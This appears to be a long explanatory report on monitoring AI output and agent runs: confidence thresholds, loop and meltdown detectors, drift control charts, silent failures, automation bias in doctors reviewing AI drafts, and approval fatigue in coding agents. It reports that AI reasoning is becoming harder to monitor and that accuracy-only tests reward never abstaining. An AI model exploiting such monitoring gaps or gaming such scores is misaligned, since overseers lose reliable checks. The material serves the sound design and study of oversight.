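The Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence on every question. Its actual score of 0.103 was better, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers. But a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and those are easy to mark as doubtful. Confidence should be less informative in a system whose questions all look alike.

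Rabanser and colleagues found the same split in agents, with newer models improving more consistently in calibration than in discrimination. Measured calibration also improved markedly when they dropped the faulty customer-service tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a model that solved the task look overconfident.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a tester has run a model on 1,000 representative cases with known answers, and 100 of its answers were wrong.

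| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 90–94% | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 80–89% | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| 60–79% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Below 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A review costs $3, a wrong answer that gets out costs $30, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong answers they see. Review is worth its cost when

chance of being wrong × 0.8 × $30 > $3

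which means a chance of more than 12.5%. The system should therefore send every answer below 90% confidence to review. That is 300 answers containing 76 errors, of which reviewers catch about 61, so 39 wrong answers get out instead of 100. Reviewing 300 answers at random would catch only 24. Including the damage from the remaining errors, the total cost is about $2,080, compared with $3,000 for no review and $3,600 for reviewing everything.

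The calculation uses the measured share of wrong answers in each confidence band, so it works even if the model's stated confidence is badly calibrated. It needs redoing for every new model version.

A system can also let the model abstain (decline to answer). If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 9 points, that threshold is 90%. With no penalty, guessing never lowers the score, so a test that counts only right answers rewards a model for never abstaining. Reports should give the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy on those questions, because a model can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest few.

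A model can refuse to answer for reasons other than doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for particular words from well-known books, most refusals were on copyright grounds. The researchers also cite earlier work in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions.

### Errors that no disagreement reveals

Agreement between runs gives no warning of systematic errors, because a model that misreads a contract the same way every time agrees with itself perfectly. Suppose right answers are the same on every run, and so is a share s of the wrong ones. The monitor can separate the remaining wrong answers from the right ones, but for the share s it can only toss a coin. Its AUROC is then at most

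(1 − s) × 1 + s × 0.5 = 1 − s/2

In the tests on financial questions discussed under voting, 60% of errors came with strong agreement. At that rate, the limit is 0.7 no matter how many runs the system does. The only threshold that catches those errors also sends every right answer to review.

A learned detector can do better if its training cases include similar errors that people have already found. But if people review only the doubtful answers, the training cases will include no confident errors. In the table above, a random 10% of the answers with at least 95% confidence would contain about one error in every 50 answers. Reviewing such a sample is tedious, but without it neither the detector nor the threshold can get better at catching confident errors, which matter most.

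### Failing runs

An agent's run offers more to monitor than a single answer does. But a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working toward a result, is becoming a less reliable source of warnings, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Asking a model for its confidence during a run also has problems. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that a mid-sized open model was overconfident in the first quarter of a run, underconfident in the middle and overconfident again in the last quarter. In that last quarter, when a monitor might have to stop a bad final action, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.233, nearly twice the figure for whole runs. On the same 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than the open model but worse calibrated, with a gap of 0.248 against 0.125.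 A monitor can't easily correct for the shifts between overconfidence and underconfidence, because nobody knows during a run how much of it is left. The paper recommends comparing any confidence-based monitor with a simple baseline that uses only information available at that point in the run, such as the number of steps so far.

Checking intermediate results is more dependable when a program can do it. An agent moving customer records could stop after each batch while a program compares the totals. Suppose a task has 40 steps, each with a 2% chance of a random error. The whole run succeeds 45% of the time, so if the only check comes at the end and every failure means starting over, one success takes about 90 steps on average. With a reliable check every ten steps and a restart from the last good point, a success takes about 49. An agent that fails the same step every time will retry forever,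 so the system needs to limit retries and pass the task to a person when the limit is reached.

Splitting a long task into short ones can make it more likely to succeed, but the gain comes from checking each piece. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting, and estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success on their longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. But if a task is split into four independent pieces, each with a 92.9% chance of success, all four succeed only 74% of the time. If a check catches each failed piece and the agent may retry it once, the figure rises to 98%, provided the failures are random.

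Loops are the easiest failure to detect. Khanal and colleagues ended a run when the agent had called the same tool with the same arguments three times within six steps. This rule raises a false alarm when an agent has good reason to keep checking whether a long job has finished. It also misses an agent that repeats a search with one word changed each time. It also helps to compare the state of the work, such as the files and test results, and raise an alarm if nothing has changed for 15 or 20 steps.

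Their meltdown detector checks for the opposite pattern, an agent jumping between tools. It raises an alarm when the entropy of the last five tool calls is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier. Entropy depends only on how many times each tool was called, so five calls can produce only seven different values.

| How the five calls divide among tools | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold? |
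|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

In effect, the detector only checks whether the agent has used at least four different tools. Khanal and colleagues give an example of disorganised behaviour in which an agent reads, writes, reads, searches, reads and writes again. The detector would miss this because the agent uses only three tools, yet ordinary, varied work can trigger it. The researchers set the threshold using short tasks and agents with seven tools. An agent with three tools could never trigger the detector, and one with fifty might trigger it constantly.

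A run that triggers such an alarm is often still worth continuing. The detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, where about 80% of runs succeeded. Suppose that of 1,000 such runs, it flags 80 of the 200 that will fail and 112 of the 800 that will succeed. Stopping every flagged run would then end more good runs than bad ones.

The decision also depends on how much work is left. Let q be the chance that a flagged run succeeds, p the chance for a fresh run, R the steps remaining and C the steps in a full run. Continuing costs R steps and, if the run fails, a fresh start as well, while restarting costs C/p steps on average. Continuing is cheaper when

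q > p × R / C

Here q is 112/192, or 58%, and p is 80%, so restarting is worthwhile only if more than about 73% of the work remains. This assumes that a final check will catch a failure and that the run can do no harm in the meantime.

Khanal and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a middle course in which the system saves the work, clears the agent's accumulated history and continues from the last checkpoint that passed. This seems sensible for a variety alarm. A loop, a second failed checkpoint or an exhausted budget justifies ending the run at a point where it can stop safely. If the next action is hard to undo, any alarm justifies holding it until a person has reviewed it. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, from extra logging, through pausing and human confirmation, to isolating the system.

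### Declining quality

Drift is a change in a deployed system's quality over time. It can come from a new model version, from faults in the machines and software that serve the model, or from a change in what users ask. Putting the same test questions to the live system every day or week can reveal the first two causes. To notice a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, a tester needs about

n = ((1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

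questions. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall.

| Fall in accuracy | Questions needed | Errors expected before | Errors expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | about 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 99% to 98% | about 800 | 8 | 16 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | about 8,000 | 8 | 16 |

Each row shows a doubling of the error rate. To detect the doubling, you need enough questions to produce about eight errors at the normal rate, which takes longer when the system is more reliable.

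These figures are slightly optimistic. With 150 questions, an alarm set at 12 errors has a 7% chance of going off when accuracy hasn't fallen. Setting it at 13 brings that chance below 4%, but the alarm then detects a fall from 95% to 90% only 75% of the time. The figures also depend on knowing the normal accuracy well. If it comes from one earlier test of the same size, detecting the same fall takes about 340 questions in each test.

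Asking the same questions each time makes the comparison more sensitive. If the model now gets five questions wrong that it used to get right reliably, and none has changed the other way, luck would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). The questions have to be hard enough that a slightly worse model would start getting some of them wrong.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Factories solved this problem with control charts, which plot each day's result against limits that normal variation rarely crosses. Suppose a system answers 200 test questions a day with 95% accuracy. It makes ten errors on an average day, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the limit is three standard deviations above the average, the alarm goes off at 20 errors, which happens by chance about once a year. If accuracy falls to 90%, more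 than half of days set off the alarm, so the operator usually knows within two days.

A fall to 93% would take about two weeks to show up this way. A running total would reveal it in about a week, with roughly as few false alarms. Each day the operator adds the number of errors minus 12, which is halfway between the normal 10 and the 14 expected after the fall, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 12. If the model's errors are mostly systematic, it gets the same questions wrong every day and the results vary less than these limits allow for, so limits based on a few weeks of real results are better.

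Someone has to mark a fresh sample of real cases to detect a change in what users ask, because fixed questions can't reveal it. Pan and colleagues also suggest watching for shifts in the inputs and in how often the model abstains or staff override it. These signals are quicker to collect than marked answers but give only indirect evidence about quality.

### Faults that looked like bad luck

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in how the company served its models.

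On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. In late August, a separate fault made some servers produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A third change exposed a compiler bug that could make the software skip the most probable next token. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on what the machine had just done and whether debugging tools were on.

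This looked to users like random error, since the same request could fail and then succeed. But some users had far more trouble than others, because the system tended to keep each user on the same server, and someone who reached a wrong one was likely to stay there. About 30% of the people using the coding agent Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

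Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Such faults are also hard to see in an average score. If normal accuracy is 95% and every misrouted request fails, the sample-size formula gives about 5,300 questions to detect the drop when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and only about 21 when 16% are, as in the worst hour. If misrouting spoiled just one in ten of the answers that would have been right, detecting the drop would take about 1,400 questions even in that hour. The questions would also need to be sent as if from many separate users, because a single session might never reach a faulty server.

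Checks for a specific symptom need far less data. An English answer should almost never contain Thai characters, so a filter on all traffic could raise an alarm after a handful of cases. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also admitted that it had no clear way to connect the complaints with recent changes. Operators can make such connections easier to spot by marking every change to the model, prompt, servers or routing on the same chart as the test results.

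### What readers of the output found

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In every case, the automated indicators showed nothing wrong while the system was failing, for periods ranging from 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the output found about 70% of the failures, although the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

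In one incident, a damaged character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake stored the error message where the next model's news input belonged. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it in a routine digest. No part of the system had stopped working, and a reader who knew the industry was better placed to catch the error than any of the tests.

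Monitors failed silently too. For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty command and reported success. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked a backup. The tools used to investigate it were also blocked and returned empty results that looked normal. A monitor therefore has to report when it could not check something, rather than reporting that it found nothing.

Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

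The 70% figure comes from one system and one author, who also runs the system and wrote up the incidents with help from Claude. The study includes only failures that the tests missed and someone eventually noticed, so it can't show how many failures tests catch or how many remain undiscovered. An operator who read the output less closely would also find fewer failures. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and reports that this still finds more silent failures than the automated checks.

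## What people catch and miss when they check AI output

People who read a system's output can find failures that every automated check missed, but automation makes people worse at finding them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using factories and cockpits as examples. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching the machine may perform like a beginner when taking over.

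Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge noted that people learn to understand a process by working on it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Early automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. It was also contradictory to install a computer because it made better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions were acceptable.

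An accountant who only approves reports drafted by a model reads mostly good ones, has to catch the occasional bad one, and no longer writes any. A designer should treat such a reviewer like any other checker, with a miss rate that someone has to measure.

### Long watches and rare errors

Even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge took this finding from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down the readings without taking them in.

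People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers will therefore probably miss a larger share of errors when checking a system that seldom makes them than they did on a test set full of errors.

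Even a fully attentive reviewer has reason to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a brief with nine financial figures. Each figure takes 3 minutes to look up, so checking all nine takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking every figure is worthwhile only if the chance that the brief contains an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%.

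Suppose a new model version reduces that chance from 10% to 4%. With the old version, a reviewer who caught 80% of errors let 2% of briefs through with a mistake. With the new version, checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time, but if the reviewer stops, 4% of briefs get through with a mistake, twice as many as before. If an error would waste 1,000 hours instead of 10, the threshold for checking falls to a 0.045% chance of error, and the reviewer should keep checking. *Counting the Bandages* tested its predictions only on an AI reviewer, which did check more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted.

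### Reviewers given wrong answers

Researchers can measure reviewers' miss rate by putting errors into AI output and counting how many the reviewers miss. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary care doctors, who each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Yet 90% of them agreed the drafts were trustworthy. If a model made errors in 3% of its drafts, reviewers with this miss rate would miss the errors in 2% of all drafts.

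To judge how well people check AI output, we need to know both how many errors they miss and how often they object to correct output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, in 1,000 ratings with 50 errors, they would catch 22 errors and dispute 95 correct ratings, so about four in five objections would be mistaken.

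Wrong advice can also damage a reviewer's own reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

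The doctors who received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which were altered. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from those three, the gap on them was about 28 points.

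The comparison group received good advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product would be wrong far less often,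 so these figures don't show how much harm to expect in a clinic.

A missing warning can also mislead people. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Doctors may be less easily misled in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content.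 But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

### Why a model's errors are hard to notice

A model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible. Some of the trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said this could cause bias, and three admitted that a model's output had once nearly swayed them too far.

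Reviewers also look for errors in the wrong places, because they rely on what they know about how people make mistakes. A junior analyst who has handled difficult statistics well probably hasn't invented the references, but a model that has done the same may have.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because a list of five sensible tests looks complete even if a vital sixth is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scored the advice of 24 AI systems on cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

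Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, so the reviewer can spot it without redoing the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one.

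Most reviewers also read the AI's answer before forming their own view, and an answer is harder to reject when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

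When the doctors had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they were less likely to keep their own if they thought at least one source supported the AI. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged the sources. Those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

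### When a person and a model do better together

People can add a lot when they make mistakes on different cases from the model and can tell which of the two to believe. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

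When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). The researchers illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
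| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People using the AI came close to that level for birds but fell far short of it for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Later trials with language models fit the overall pattern. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2026 meta-analysis by G. Wang and colleagues found that doctors with a language model did better on average than unaided doctors on several diagnostic measures, although *AI Consilium* (2026) stresses that the effects varied and the risk of bias was substantial. The same meta-analysis found that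 a doctor and a model together did not reliably beat the better of the two alone, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026).

Reviewers lose some of the benefit of AI by ignoring good advice. In a randomised trial, Wu and colleagues gave 101 US doctors six cases each, with different access to AI. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had made. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the model's advice alone, evidently because the doctors and the model missed different things.

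The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the 74 pooled papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Without practice or feedback, reviewers have little chance to discover where the AI is weak.

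### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In randomised trials, software that marks suspicious spots in real time has helped doctors find adenomas in more patients. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who are used to the software perform without it, using 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

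Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of lost skill, calls this result an early signal. The study compared two periods without a control group, so differences in patients or season, or some wider trend, could explain part of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had become less able to see adenomas or just less watchful, or whether the effect lasts. If doctors had got used to waiting for the software's prompt, reminding them that the software is off might be enough, but a real loss of skill would take practice to restore.

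Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. In office work, reviewers could similarly do some cases from scratch and have their results scored. This would maintain their skill and show whether their unaided performance was falling. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

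### Measuring the overlap at each site

Whether a doctor will catch a model's errors depends partly on whether the same cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. Doctors record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information. Both are then scored against a reference standard.

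| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Doctor wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The doctors are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). Both are actually wrong on 1.5%, 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If the model is adopted, a second doctor independently judges any case on which the model and the first doctor disagree. In the example, that would be at least 14% of cases.

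There is some evidence that people and models complement each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues (2025) on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. But Amoei and colleagues also note that mammograms that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI. They know of no published table like the one above for unaided doctors and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

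The proposed limit is very hard to satisfy with a realistic number of cases. Even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An audit of ordinary size can therefore detect a strong overlap in errors, but a good pair will almost never pass it. Hospitals also need a trustworthy reference answer for every case, and they have to repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model.

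The ratio is also too narrow a basis for rejecting a model. In the example, the model is right on 84% of the cases that doctors get wrong (8.0 / 9.5), so it could still prevent many errors. How many it would prevent depends on how the doctors respond. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors accepted correct advice 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time when they had been right. With those rates, the doctors' errors in the example would fall from 9.5% to about

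8.0 × 0.357 + 6.0 × 0.354 + 1.5 ≈ 6.5%

That is lower than either error rate alone, despite the overlap. The rates come from a different setting, so a hospital would have to measure its own. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend a second audit in which doctors use the model. They also recommend continued checks after it goes live, because a new version can be more accurate on average but worse at catching what the doctors miss.

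### What helps reviewers

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers, but explanations have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For a contract summary, a pointer to the exact clause is therefore more useful than a long argument that the summary is right.

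Listing sources has had mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. In the dermatology study, people had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers when the sources seemed to support them. Links probably help people who open them and find that the source doesn't support the answer, but a source on the right topic can also make a wrong answer look correct.

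Feedback may make explanations more useful. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when they got explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between them could explain the results. Feedback is also often slow or unavailable in real work. For example, the correct diagnosis may emerge months later or never.

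Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer has worked in some settings. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer among 70 US doctors. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%.

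That trial had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about which order protects better against wrong advice. It did reveal a problem with having the doctor judge first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen them, but in only 3% when it answered first. A system that asks the person to judge first should therefore hide that judgement from the model until the model has answered.

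Warnings about particular answers have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't show which one helped. The planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to recognise than ChatGPT's natural errors. Other models often share those natural errors, so they could give a wrong answer a green light, which could do harm.

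The doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training, so training alone is not enough to prevent this. But the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because everyone in it was trained.

Planting errors is a well-established way to measure reviewers' performance, but none of these trials tested whether it improves that performance. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study Bainbridge cites, operators with computer help did worse because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

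That objection is weaker if reviewers know that the system plants errors, and if it reveals each one right after the decision and removes any they miss before the work goes out. Planted errors would make faults less rare and give reviewers the quick feedback that real work seldom provides. The planted errors need to resemble the model's own mistakes, including omissions, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes. At two a week, each reviewer would see about 100 a year, enough to estimate that person's miss rate to within about 10 percentage points.

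## Where to put people: approval, sampling, second reading and takeover

Reviewers have limited attention, and it declines as they work. A designer can use it by having them approve each action before it happens, handle only the cases that a monitor flags, audit a random sample afterwards, do the work independently of the model and compare results, or stand by to take over in an emergency.

| Arrangement | Failures it suits | Cost in time | How it decays |
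|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Harmful actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to recognise | Grows with the number of actions, and the system waits | People approve by reflex or switch the prompts off |
| Handling flagged cases | Random errors and others that give some sign | Grows with the number of flags, which can jump | False alarms teach staff to dismiss flags |
| Auditing a random sample | Systematic errors and drift, when single errors are cheap to reverse | Whatever the designer sets | Managers shrink a sample that finds little |
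| Reading independently | Systematic errors and omissions that people don't share | A full job for every case, plus settling disagreements | Readers start looking at the model's answer first |
| Taking over | Slow failures with plenty of warning | Long stretches of standby | Skills fade, and many systems may need help at once |

### Approving each action

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan requires one decision about a whole piece of work, while permission prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day. People also reject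 plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of unsafe plans they catch.

Anthropic measured a catch rate in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who each saw a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a session in a test environment. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can check commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also testing a feature it was about to make the default.

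The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, compared with about 16 if their decisions had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring both to approve a command would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

People also turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. Some of the attention may shift from approving steps to monitoring the agent, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s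 Claude Code* describes an earlier study in which experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex work.

Confirmations had already become meaningless on the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which led to deaths and serious injuries. When the machine detected what it classed as a minor fault, it paused, and the operator could press P for "proceed" to resume treatment with the same settings. The operator could do this five times before the machine required a full reset (*The Operator Interface*). Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64.

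According to lecture slides from Hebrew University, the machine paused up to 40 times a day. A pause usually meant that the patient had not received the full dose, so pressing P was usually right. Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, writes in Military Times that one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. Faulty software caused the overdoses, but asking the operator to confirm could hardly have prevented them, because even a careful operator could not tell a dangerous pause from a harmless one.

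An approver therefore needs few prompts, and each has to show what approval will do. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each prompt takes 10 seconds, the approver spends 33 minutes giving mostly reflexive answers. Reading five plans for three minutes each takes 15 minutes. Rules or a classifier still have to check the individual steps, because an agent can depart from its plan. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

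### Flagged cases and random samples

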